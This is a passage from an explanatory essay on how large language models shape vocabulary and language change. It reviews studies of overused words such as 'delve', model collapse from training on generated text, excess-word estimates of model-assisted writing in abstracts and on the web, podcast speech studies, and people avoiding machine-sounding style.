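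Informal writing online shortens the delay before a usage from conversation reaches the training text, and slang that begins on internet forums may reach it with no delay. Recordings of phone calls would also shorten the delay, and at least one start-up offers to pay people for them, but according to the essay, collecting them on a large scale would probably raise serious privacy concerns.

Post-training then changes how often a model uses particular words. Human raters often compare two answers and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those chosen. If raters even slightly prefer answers that contain a particular word, the adjustment can make the word much more frequent than it was in the training text.

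The best-known example is "delve", which suddenly became common in scientific papers after ChatGPT's release. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that had become much more frequent in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT used more often than human authors did. They considered several possible causes and found no evidence that the overuse came from the training text, the design of the network or the choice of algorithm.

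Human ratings were a more promising explanation. Juzek and Ward compared Meta's Llama model before and after post-training, and found results consistent with post-training having made the overused words more probable. But when they asked people online to judge texts with and without such words, the results were inconclusive, and participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. Some may already have associated "delve" with ChatGPT, which people later began to avoid imitating.

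Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), provides stronger evidence. Juzek and Ward identified words that a newer Llama model used more after post-training, then imitated the rating process by asking participants to choose between versions of a text with and without these words. Participants systematically preferred the versions with them. This shows that ordinary comparisons of this kind can produce a preference for such words. It does not prove that OpenAI's raters caused ChatGPT to overuse "delve", because the company has not published the ratings. Juzek and Ward also point out that raters and readers may expect different words.

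A model's sentence can lack a new word because of lag and contain an old one that post-training has made unusually common. Retraining on newer text would reduce the lag, but the overuse would return if raters still preferred the same words.

### Training on text from earlier models

Newer models also learn partly from text that older ones wrote. Some of it enters the training data by accident, when developers collect web pages that people wrote with an assistant. Developers also add some deliberately, and Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An old model's language can therefore influence a new model after the old one is retired, which increases the average lag, as the earlier calculation showed.

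If language models learned only from other models' writing, rare forms would gradually disappear, mainly by chance. This is called model collapse. When each new model learns only from a sample of the previous model's writing, a rare word expected to appear three times in that sample has about a 5% chance of not appearing at all. The next model then has no evidence that the word exists and almost never writes it, so the word is unlikely to return. A common word is very unlikely to be lost this way. The process is the same random copying as in the voter model, with language models in place of speakers, and it reduces variety without favouring old or new words. Developers also often set models to choose more probable words, which removes rare forms faster.

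Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model, with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text generated by the one before. Later versions were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text and increasingly produced strange output. When given a prompt about medieval church-building, the ninth version listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

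The experiment assumed that each version learned from the output of the one before and that nobody added new human writing. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original Wikipedia text in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues examined a more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where developers keep all earlier text and add the new output to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, *n*. If the data accumulates, the error grows instead in proportion to at most

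1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times its original size with replacement but at most about 1.55 times with accumulation. Experiments with small language models trained on children's stories agreed: collapse occurred when generated stories replaced the originals and did not when they accumulated.

A model that avoids collapse can still fall out of date. The human text in these experiments all dated from the start. A developer who kept the writing of 2022 and added only model output would preserve the rare words of 2022, but the collection would contain no words that people coined in 2026. How well models keep up with language change depends on how much new human text each one learns from.

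Suppose that a fraction *f* of each new model's training text is fresh human writing, and the rest is the previous model's output. Suppose also that each model uses a certain variant only *b* times as often as its training text does, where *b* is below 1 because raters prefer something more formal. If people's own usage stays constant at *h*, the variant's share in the training text settles at

*fh*/(1 − (1 − *f*)*b*).

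The table gives the result for a variant that each model uses 20% less often than its training text does (*b* = 0.8).

| Fresh human text | Variant's share in the training text, compared with human usage |
|---|---|
| 76% | 94% |
| 33% | 71% |
| 10% | 36% |
| None | 11% after ten rounds, and still falling |

The first row corresponds to the estimate cited earlier that a model had helped to write 24% of corporate press releases, assuming it wrote all of their text. At that level, the loop weakens the variant only slightly. The loop becomes a serious problem only if fresh human text becomes scarce. For words like "delve", *b* in the same formula is above 1, so each round increases the overuse.

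These figures are probably too pessimistic, because people don't publish everything a model writes. They reject some drafts and edit others, and may put back a word the model removed. Developers also filter the text they collect, although a filter that removes badly written pages may also remove slang.

Fresh human text could become scarcer if people have little reason to supply it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes this as a social dilemma. In its mathematical model, people work in pairs, and each person can do their share themselves, leave it to AI, or do nothing. Using AI saves a person effort, but AI output gets worse as more people use it, because later models learn from that output. Most of the harm from one person's use of AI therefore falls on other people.

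In one example from Baumann and colleagues, work that people do themselves is worth 4.5 units, and doing it uses up 2. Using AI uses up only 1.5, but the value of its output falls by up to 2 units as more people use it. Their equations then imply that half the population uses AI and the average payoff drops from 2.5 to 2.25, so everyone would have been better off without it. They assume that collapse occurs and do not test how severe it is, so these numbers only illustrate the incentive to use AI.

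They also point out that the loop is stronger when output becomes public, because journalism, fiction and scientific papers can become training text, while private transcripts and summaries usually don't. If an assistant replaces "tokenmaxxing" in a private e-mail, the edit affects the recipient but probably not the next model. The same edit in a press release can affect both.

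## Word frequencies in writing since ChatGPT

Written vocabulary has changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mainly because certain existing words, such as "crucial" and "underscore", became much more common. Researchers have counted these words in scientific papers, web pages, press releases and news. Most wanted to know how many people write with a model, so their counts are only indirect evidence about whether models slow language change.

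### The excess-word method

During the Covid pandemic, researchers estimated the death toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They used 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word.

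To project a word's share for 2024, they extended its trend from 2021 to 2022 by two more years. They left out 2023 because models might already have affected it. If *p* is the observed share and *q* the projected one, then

*q*₂₀₂₄ = *p*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*p*₂₀₂₂ − *p*₂₀₂₁, 0).

For example, if 20% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 21% did in 2022, the projection for 2024 is 23%. The surplus is the observed frequency *p* minus the projected frequency *q*. If a word was becoming rarer, the projection stays at its 2022 level, so the method tends to underestimate the surplus. For rare words, the ratio *p*/*q* is more informative than the difference.

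"Potential" was already common in 2022, when Mark Liberman counted it in about 26% of PubMed's entries (*Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, Language Log). Kobak and colleagues found that the share of abstracts containing it in 2024 was 5.2 percentage points higher than the earlier trend predicted. PubMed indexes about 1.5 million papers a year, so the surplus was roughly 78,000 abstracts. If language models caused all of it, they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts.

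"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected, but it is too rare to be used by itself to estimate how many abstracts models had processed. Liberman pointed out that only 0.6% of the entries for 2024 contained a form of "delve". Kobak and colleagues therefore combined words. The share of abstracts with at least one of ten common words, including "additionally", "crucial" and "insights", was 13.4 percentage points above its projection. For a separate set of 291 rarer words, the difference was 13.6 points. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The figure was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and 20% for those from China or South Korea, though native speakers may simply be better at removing words that sound unnatural.

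Liberman doubted the inference, because words go in and out of fashion without language models. In PubMed, "explore" has been gaining on "investigate" for about 25 years, and "delve" has been gaining on "explore" since 2009. But Kobak and colleagues also ran their calculation for earlier years, and from 2013 to 2019 no word had a gap of more than one percentage point. In 2021, 190 words passed their threshold for unusual growth, almost all of them related to the pandemic, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words passed it, and almost all were style words, mostly verbs that would fit a paper on any subject. Ordinary fashion had not produced anything similar in the previous decade. Fashion may still have influenced which words rose, since *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) notes that many of the words models overuse were already becoming more common before 2022.

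### Estimates of how much text involves a model

The gap understates the use of models, because some of the abstracts that a model edited would have contained the word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for this. Let β be the share of texts that involve a model, *m* the share of those texts that contain the word, and *h* the share of other texts that do. The observed share is then (1 − β)*h* + β*m*, which gives

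β = (observed − *h*)/(*m* − *h*).

The share of model-edited texts that contain a given word, *m*, is unknown, but it can't be more than 1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in Holzwarth and colleagues' collection contained "these", compared with a projected 33%. The share of abstracts a model had worked on, β, was therefore at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 25%. They then used large sets of words, chosen so that nearly every text a model had worked on would contain at least one of them. This makes *m* almost 1, so the same calculation gives an estimate of β instead of a minimum.

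By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of language model use by December 2025. A paper counts even if a model edited only one paragraph. When passages of equal length were compared, 68% of discussion sections and 32% of methods sections showed such signs. These estimates depend on a projection that now reaches three years past the last unaffected data. They also count words that people picked up from models and now use unaided as signs of model use.

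On the web as a whole, the share is much lower. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, which scores each page from 0 to 1 based on statistical differences between human and machine writing, and counted the pages that scored 0.2 or more.

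In July 2026, 10% of the pages met this criterion, but many web pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, the share was 35%. According to the Pew Research Center, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random sample. The program also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of these must have been false alarms. In early 2026, it flagged about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

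The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the firm Graphite, which found that about half of new online articles were AI-generated and that this share had not grown since January 2025. Graphite counted only articles of at least 100 words, while Pew's dated pages also include other kinds of page.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted some features typical of machine writing in pages published since ChatGPT's release. "Model-favoured words" are 27 words such as "delve", "tapestry" and "vibrant", and "negative parallelism" means phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y". The figures are uses per 10,000 words.

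| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item of a list | 34.0 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| Model-favoured words | 11.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Negative parallelism | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The words had doubled in frequency by early 2025 and rose little after that, while em dashes became common mostly after early 2025. The starting figures are probably the least reliable, because few pages in the early 2023 snapshots could have been new enough to count.

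Political writing has changed in a similar way. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em dashes became more common in press releases from members of the US Congress between 2021 and 2025. The odds for a combined measure of three common words from Kobak and colleagues' list were 1.57 times as high in the later part of the period as in the earlier part. But a new Congress and a new administration began work in January 2025, and new staff may have brought different writing habits.

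Growth in the detected use of language models in company press releases and consumer complaints had slowed by 2024. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) says this may be because most of the likely users had already started, or because newer models write text that is harder to detect. If the text is harder to detect, it is also harder to rank kinds of writing by how much their writers rely on models.

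### Korean and other languages

In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) applied the excess-word method to 398,296 Korean abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026. Korean verbs take many endings, so Lee first reduced each verb to its dictionary form. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of the abstracts from 2026, compared with the 5.3% projected from its use in 2018 to 2022. Plainer expressions declined, and *araboda* ("look into") fell to about a quarter of its projected share.

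Lee also had models from three providers write 1,437 Korean abstracts from 2019 titles and texts. Many of the rising words appeared in this output at least as often as in real abstracts from 2026, while most of the declining words hardly appeared at all. This is good evidence that models caused much of the shift, since the subjects of these abstracts predate ChatGPT.

The change in Korean began in late 2024, about a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. The favoured words have changed since then. The verb for "contribute" fell from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026, while the adjective for "mere" reached 12.3%, compared with a projected 1.1%. A Korean model released in December 2024 favoured the words that had peaked that year, so the abstracts' vocabulary seems to change with the generation of models their authors use.

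Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, found smaller changes in news writing. For each language, Juzek gave a version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the real ones. In 26 languages, the 20 words the model overused most became more common in news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Across all 34 languages, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Korean was an exception, which fits the late start that Lee found. A verb meaning "emphasise" was among the overused words in 24 of the languages, so models seem to push unrelated languages towards some of the same ideas.

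### Rapid change in old words

Users' writing changed very quickly even though the vocabulary of a snapshot model is fixed. By Liberman's figures, entries with a form of "delve" rose from 35 to 591 per 100,000 between 2022 and the first half of 2024. Over two years, that is a growth rate of about 1.4 per year, almost three times the 0.5 assumed earlier for a successful slang word. "Delve" was centuries old, so the models increased the use of an existing word that had been rare in these texts rather than introducing a new one.

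*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common English words in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 of the words surged, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, probably because developers updated their models and writers learned to avoid the word. Chat assistants have so far promoted some words for only a year or two, whereas old written standards kept the same forms in use for centuries.

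The words that declined are more likely to show slowing. In English they include "good", "show", "happen" and "kind", which Bekkerman and colleagues describe as short, plain alternatives that models often avoid. If written English was still moving closer to speech, as Hinrichs and Szmrecsanyi found for the late twentieth century, models may be holding back or reversing that trend in scientific writing. To test this, researchers would have to check whether informal words that were becoming more common before 2022 are now less common than projected. Such a shortfall would not be enough to show that models slowed the trend, because the growth of any successful word eventually levels off.

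Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, came closer to measuring the rate of change. They listed the most frequent content words in each year's abstracts on arXiv, a website for scientific papers, and counted how many were not on the previous year's list. This turnover rose sharply starting in 2023. The number of distinct words also grew faster than before, the opposite of what we would expect if models were suppressing new vocabulary.

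However, the later period includes only two years of turnover, and new research topics can also change which words are most frequent. For instance, computer scientists have been writing increasingly about AI. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found significant changes in the use of 13% of the words in its scientific texts and attributed some to new topics and others to the style of models. Names and misprints also count as distinct words, as they did in Google's books.

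Bekkerman and colleagues found no comparable break. The trend in the variety of words within papers did not change significantly in 2022, and the density of technical terms kept rising. Their list of terms comes from Wikipedia and does not separate recent terms from old ones, so new terms could have spread more slowly without affecting the total.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from people's own usage. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model's text from the writing of someone who has adopted the model's vocabulary, though they expect such adoption to have a much smaller and slower effect. In 2026, only 7.3% of Lee's abstracts with a rising word also contained the plainer verb *salpyeoboda* ("look at"), compared with 12.7% of the other abstracts. This difference hints at rewriting by models, which can replace all of an abstract's old verbs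 at once, whereas people who picked up new words one at a time would probably keep using many of their old ones. But an author who had learned the whole style would produce the same pattern.

### The missing test on new words

No one seems to have published a study of whether words coined after 2022 spread more slowly where people write with models than where they don't. The excess-word method can't answer this by itself, because a word coined in 2024 has no earlier trend. Its projected frequency is zero, so every use counts as surplus, even if the word might have spread faster without models. Researchers would have to compare the word's spread in registers where people write with models and registers where they don't.

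Researchers would first need a list of new words that includes those that never caught on, which dictionaries' words of the year leave out. The list could contain every word that first reached some low frequency on Reddit in a given period, whether or not it later spread. It should also record which of them a model could replace with an older word.

The registers compared should differ in how much their writers use language models but otherwise be as similar as possible. Corporate press releases and Reddit posts differ a great deal in formality, audience and subject. The discussion and methods sections of scientific papers are a better match, because both sections of a paper have the same authors and date, and Holzwarth and colleagues found twice as much model use in one as in the other. Slang is rare in both, so this comparison would mainly test new technical terms. Comparing .com with .edu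 pages would cover more everyday words, but their writers differ more.

The researchers would also need a baseline of words coined before ChatGPT, for example between 2012 and 2018. Suppose those words grew at a rate of 0.50 per year on Reddit and 0.40 in press releases, and words coined after 2022 grow at 0.50 and 0.32. The difference between the registers has widened from 0.10 to 0.18, and models might have caused this additional slowing of 0.08. These figures are invented, and 0.08 is also the reduction in the earlier S-curve example.

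If the difference between registers varied from word to word with a standard deviation of 0.3, researchers would need about 220 words from each period for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. That is feasible, since the word-tracking sites and dictionaries list hundreds of new words, but measuring the rarest ones would require very large collections of text from every month.

Even a clear result would not show that models had removed the words, because writers who use assistants might avoid new words anyway. Lee gave models 100 real abstracts to polish and compared the results with the originals. Researchers could test for removal more directly by doing the same with recent messages and articles that contain words from after a model's training cutoff, then counting how many of those words remain. The companies that run writing assistants could also count how often users restore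 a word that a model removed, because their software can record the original, the suggested edit and the text the user keeps.

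## Word choice in speech since ChatGPT

If people say "delve" more often in unscripted conversation, their own vocabulary has probably changed, because they can't paste in a model's words as they can when writing an abstract. Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin told Scientific American that he noticed this change in himself about a year after ChatGPT's release and wanted to know whether it was happening to other people.

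### Comparing "delve" with "arc", "dose" and "Mars"

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that "delve" had become more common in academic talks on YouTube. But academics often speak from notes, which a model may have helped write, so the July 2026 version of the paper relied mainly on podcasts.

The study started with about 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. Software examined ten minutes from the middle of each episode and kept the episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. Some of these were still scripted, so three people who did not know the purpose of the study rated 399 episodes for spontaneity, listening for fillers, repetitions and corrections. A classifier trained on their ratings was about 90% accurate, and filtering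 with it left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. Some scripted episodes must have remained, and a model may have written some of the scripts since 2022.

The researchers transcribed every episode with the same program. They had noticed that "um" suddenly became more frequent in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software.

To find out which words ChatGPT prefers, they asked three GPT models to edit scientific abstracts written by people, with requests such as "Please polish this text". Let *p* be the share of abstracts that contain a word, so that its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The word's score is

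ln(odds after editing / odds before editing).

A word that appears in 1% of the abstracts before editing and 10% afterwards scores 2.4. "Delve" scored more than 4, so editing multiplied its odds of appearing in an abstract by more than 50.

The researchers then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency followed that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The mix was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with a few other words making up the rest. These words didn't need to be related to "delve" in meaning, and the researchers excluded its closest synonyms because people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. They also excluded words that ChatGPT strongly favours or avoids. If the mix continued to show how often people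 would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, any gap that opened after November 2022 is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

They also built a control in the same way for each of 100 words from the pool. None of these words departed from its control as much as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts, after adjusting for how well each control fitted before the release. This would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

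### Rising words

The table gives the gap between "delve" and its control, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
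| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The rise was clear only in science and technology, where people probably read the most text written with models. Leaving out the ten shows that used "delve" most barely changed the result, so a few enthusiasts did not cause the rise. The 44% increase in speech was much smaller than the 17-fold increase in PubMed entries containing the word over a similar period, so most of the written increase probably came from text that models had produced or edited.

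The later fall in the use of "delve" is less certain than it looks. The word dropped below its control in every group, but the drop was statistically clear only in the general sample, where there had been no clear rise. By then, the control was also a prediction more than three years ahead.

Yakura and colleagues applied the same method to 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 grew faster relative to their controls after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly. Eight grew more slowly, two of them clearly, including "underscore". On average, growth in the 36 words sped up by about 7% a year. The researchers found no such acceleration when they repeated the calculation as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still above their controls at the end of the data.

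These are all established words, so their rise is a shift in which existing words people favor. It shows that people pick up vocabulary from models, which was the least certain of Trott's three preconditions, but it is not evidence that any change has slowed.

### Words that ChatGPT avoids

Yakura and colleagues found no decline in how often people said the words that ChatGPT disfavours, although a decline would be expected if models hold those words back. Among the 1% of words that ChatGPT disfavoured most, growth changed by about −0.5% a year, well within the range expected by chance. A drop of more than about 1.6% a year would have fallen outside that range.

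In the earlier equation for a frozen model, a limit of 1.6% a year means the pull *m* is at most about 0.016 for these words in these podcasts. Even at *m* = 0.02, a regularly replaced model delayed a slow change by only about one year in 46.

This result differs from findings on writing, where Lee and Bekkerman and colleagues found that plain words became less common as words typical of the models became more common. An assistant can delete "show" from an abstract, but the abstract's author still hears the word in conversation. Models could greatly increase how often people met a word like "delve" because it was so rare in speech, but they can do little to reduce people's exposure to a common word.

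A second reason is that people could be replacing plain words with "delve" without any noticeable decline in the plain words. Suppose people say "delve" 1.4 more times per million words and "explore" 1.4 fewer times. If they used to say "explore" 70 times per million words (an invented figure), its frequency falls by only 2% over several years.

The test is also of little use for studying new words. It included only words that appeared in at least 20 episodes a month, on average, before ChatGPT's release, which rules out anything coined since. The scores came from scientific abstracts, which contain hardly any slang. The absence of a decline is good evidence that ChatGPT did not push established words out of these speakers' vocabulary, but only indirect evidence about whether a word like "tokenmaxxing" spreads more slowly in speech.

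Words for new subjects kept spreading in the same podcasts. "GPU", "Python" and "vector" became more common between 2022 and 2024 as interest in machine learning grew, although ChatGPT does not use them unusually often. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" declined. Models did not stop these speakers' language from changing, but without a comparison with earlier technical terms, nobody can tell whether "GPU" would have spread faster without the models.

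### A smaller study with an open conclusion

Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek looked for the same effect in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, using 1,326 episodes of 17 popular podcasts on science, technology and related subjects. They took equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022, about 11 million words for each period, and compared 20 AI-associated words with 87 of their synonyms. The AI-associated words became about 23% more frequent on average, while the synonyms rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

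The results for single words were mixed:

| Word | Uses per million words before 2022 | After 2022 | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141% | yes |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140% | yes |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% | no |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | +37% | yes |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | −18% | yes |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25% | yes |

The large percentage increases come from small counts. "Boast", for instance, rose from about 9 uses to about 22 in the whole collection. "Align" may have risen because more guests were discussing how to align AI with human values.

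The fall in "crucial" conflicts with Yakura and colleagues' finding that use of the word rose after ChatGPT's release. They compared its use with a projected trend, so a word declining more slowly than projected would count as a rise in their analysis and a fall in the smaller one. The 17 podcasts in the smaller analysis may also differ in topics and guests from the thousands in theirs.

Anderson and colleagues did not conclude that models caused the increase. Words that were already rising before 2022 might have entered a phase of rapid adoption anyway, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s. In that case, models amplified a change that people had started. Yakura and colleagues address this objection by controlling for earlier trends and finding no acceleration at earlier dates. I therefore give more weight to their conclusion that ChatGPT caused at least part of the rise.

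However, neither study recorded how much the speakers used chatbots, so some may have picked up "delve" from colleagues' emails or other podcasts. Anderson and colleagues suggest following individual speakers over several years and recording what they read and how they talk. The Glasgow researchers did something similar for television when they asked each adolescent about *EastEnders*.

### Sofas, couches and a chatbot

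Yakura and colleagues tested direct influence in an experiment with 496 people recruited online in April 2026. Each participant played a guessing game with the chatbot GPT-4o, typing questions to work out which of six pictures was the target, and then described that picture aloud. For each participant, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "mug" and "cup".

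During the 12 rounds of the game, participants used a word in 61% of cases if the chatbot used it, and in 17% if the chatbot used its synonym. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Afterwards, with no chatbot present, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. The rates were then 58% and 23%. Finally, they saw pictures with both words and picked the word they preferred. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence.

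Only 15 participants (3%) noticed the chatbot's choice of words. People can adopt a form without deliberately imitating anyone, as the Glasgow adolescents did with London consonants.

Because participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot, the experiment shows that the chatbot's words caused the difference. It also shows that this influence can either slow or speed up change. If "couch" is replacing "sofa", a chatbot slows the change by using "sofa" and speeds it up by using "couch".

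The conditions made participants unusually likely to adopt the chatbot's words. The researchers had picked pairs of familiar words with no strong difference in formality, so participants had no reason to avoid switching. Saying "sofa" instead of "couch" does not affect how others see the speaker, whereas using slang often does. The researchers also instructed the chatbot never to adopt a participant's synonym.

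In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and measured how far each side adapted its style to the other. People adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they do to another person, but ChatGPT adapted to them far more than people usually do. A user who types "couch" will therefore often get "couch" back. This limits how much a model can preserve old words in conversation, but not in a report it writes from a short request.

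Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, meaning that repeated use strengthens a word in long-term memory. But the experiment was a single session with a three-minute break, so the result could also be priming that fades by the next morning. Still, 53% of the participants who had used chatbots before used them more than once a day. If daily priming is enough, as Trott suggests it may be, these people could keep using a chatbot's words even if each conversation's effect is brief.

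### A speaker with thousands of listeners

Chatbots could also influence the word choice of people who don't use them. To illustrate this, Yakura and colleagues used a version of the voter model to simulate 2,000 speakers with about six contacts each. At first, 10% of the speakers preferred the word that the chatbot favours. In each round, speakers copied a randomly chosen contact 99.5% of the time. The other 0.5% of the time, they chose for themselves, with a 10% chance of picking the favoured word.

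The researchers then added a hub, a speaker committed to the favoured word and in direct contact with 0.5% to 10% of the population. The word spread much further than it did with a committed speaker who had ordinary connections, and it also reached people who had no contact with the hub.

A rough calculation shows why. A speaker connected to the hub has about seven contacts and copies the hub one time in seven. If 10% of speakers are connected, about 1.4% of all copying is from the hub. That is almost three times the 0.5% of occasions when speakers choose for themselves, and the share of people using the word eventually settles at about three-quarters. With 2% connected, it settles at about 40%.

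These levels depend on invented settings, particularly how often people choose for themselves. The simulation also assumes that the hub never changes its preference and that people don't mind sounding like it, but neither assumption held for long with "delve".

### Words that sound like a machine

ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" became widely known in early 2024. Researchers published lists of overused words, and people on social media began to treat "delve" as a sign of machine-written text. According to research reviewed in Mezeklieva's thesis, the use of "delve" in new scientific abstracts fell soon afterwards, while the use of "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which received less attention, continued to rise. Some people say they have given up "delve" or the em dash so that nobody will suspect them of using a chatbot.

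Developers also changed their models. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, according to Yakura and colleagues. The factor was 100 for GPT-4 Turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which uses the word less than people do. OpenAI made GPT-4o available to free users in May 2024, around the time "delve" peaked in podcasts.

People may therefore have said "delve" less because they avoided it or because they met it less often. I think avoidance played a part, because GPT-4o still heavily overused the word while people were saying it less. If exposure were the only cause, the word should have stayed more common than before ChatGPT until GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. However, the drop below the control in the most recent months is weak evidence of avoidance, since by then GPT-5 was removing the word from people's drafts.

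Avoidance also fits Han's view that people still choose their own variants. But people probably avoid a word only after its link to ChatGPT is publicized, since 97% of participants in the guessing game noticed nothing. "Boast" and "meticulous" may have lasted longer in podcasts than "delve" because fewer people connect them with ChatGPT.

Linguists have long known that groups use language to distinguish themselves from outsiders. Mezeklieva compares avoiding machine style to the slang of thieves and prisoners, who have to keep renewing it as outsiders learn it. Models also learn from what people write, so a style that sounds human today may sound like a machine after the next round of training. This would speed up language change, because people would have to keep finding new ways to sound human.

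Mezeklieva ran an experiment with 105 native English speakers, in 21 chains of five, to test whether people can keep doing this. The first person in each chain edited a news article of about 200 words, written by GPT-5.2, to make it more convincing as human writing. Each later person edited the previous person's version. Every participant also saw two examples of the machine's supposed current style. For the first person, these were the unedited articles from two other chains. For later participants, GPT-5.2 produced the examples by imitating the previous person's edits, so they had to make their text differ from a style that already imitated those edits.

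All 21 chains reached the fifth person. Only five participants thought they had failed to make the text sound more human, and three of those had changed nothing. Four of the five were fourth or fifth in their chain, which may mean the task was getting harder. Participants judged their own success, and no independent readers checked whether the texts sounded more human.

The edits made the texts simpler rather than more inventive. Mezeklieva measured vocabulary by how many words a text runs, on average, before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below 72%. This number fell by about ten with each participant, from starting values mostly between about 115 and 290. Sentence structure did not change consistently, and a small increase in errors was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants often said they had chosen plainer words or shortened sentences.

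In this experiment, avoiding machine style reduced variety even though everyone was trying to be different. The participants could not agree on new expressions with one another, and the result still had to read like a news article. The experiment also had no comparison group that edited the articles for some other reason, so some of the simplification may happen whenever five people in a row tidy a text.

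Mezeklieva cites the view that young people use "brain rot" slang, which is absurd and changes quickly, to maintain a human identity that AI struggles to copy. If that is right, language models could make teenagers' slang change faster while pushing news writers towards a smaller, plainer vocabulary. The evidence from speech can't test this yet, because both podcast studies covered only English and only people who choose to talk in public, most of whom are probably well past the age at which slang changes fastest.

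## Variety in writing done with language models

If language models reduce variety, later changes may have fewer variants to start from and so happen more slowly. This is an inference from how languages change, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. Researchers have mostly studied whether people who write with models write more alike.

### From variety to the rate of change

By the earlier equation, the share *x* of a variant with an advantage *s* grows at the rate *sx*(1 − *x*) without a language model. The measure of variety in the office example, the chance that two randomly chosen uses differ, is 2*x*(1 − *x*), so the share grows at *s*/2 times the variety. If assistants cut a new variant from 10% of uses to 5%, variety falls from 0.18 to 0.095, and the variant then gains share at about half its former speed. But variety falls by the same amount when a variant rises from 90% to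 95%, so low variety can mean either that a change has barely started or that it is nearly complete.

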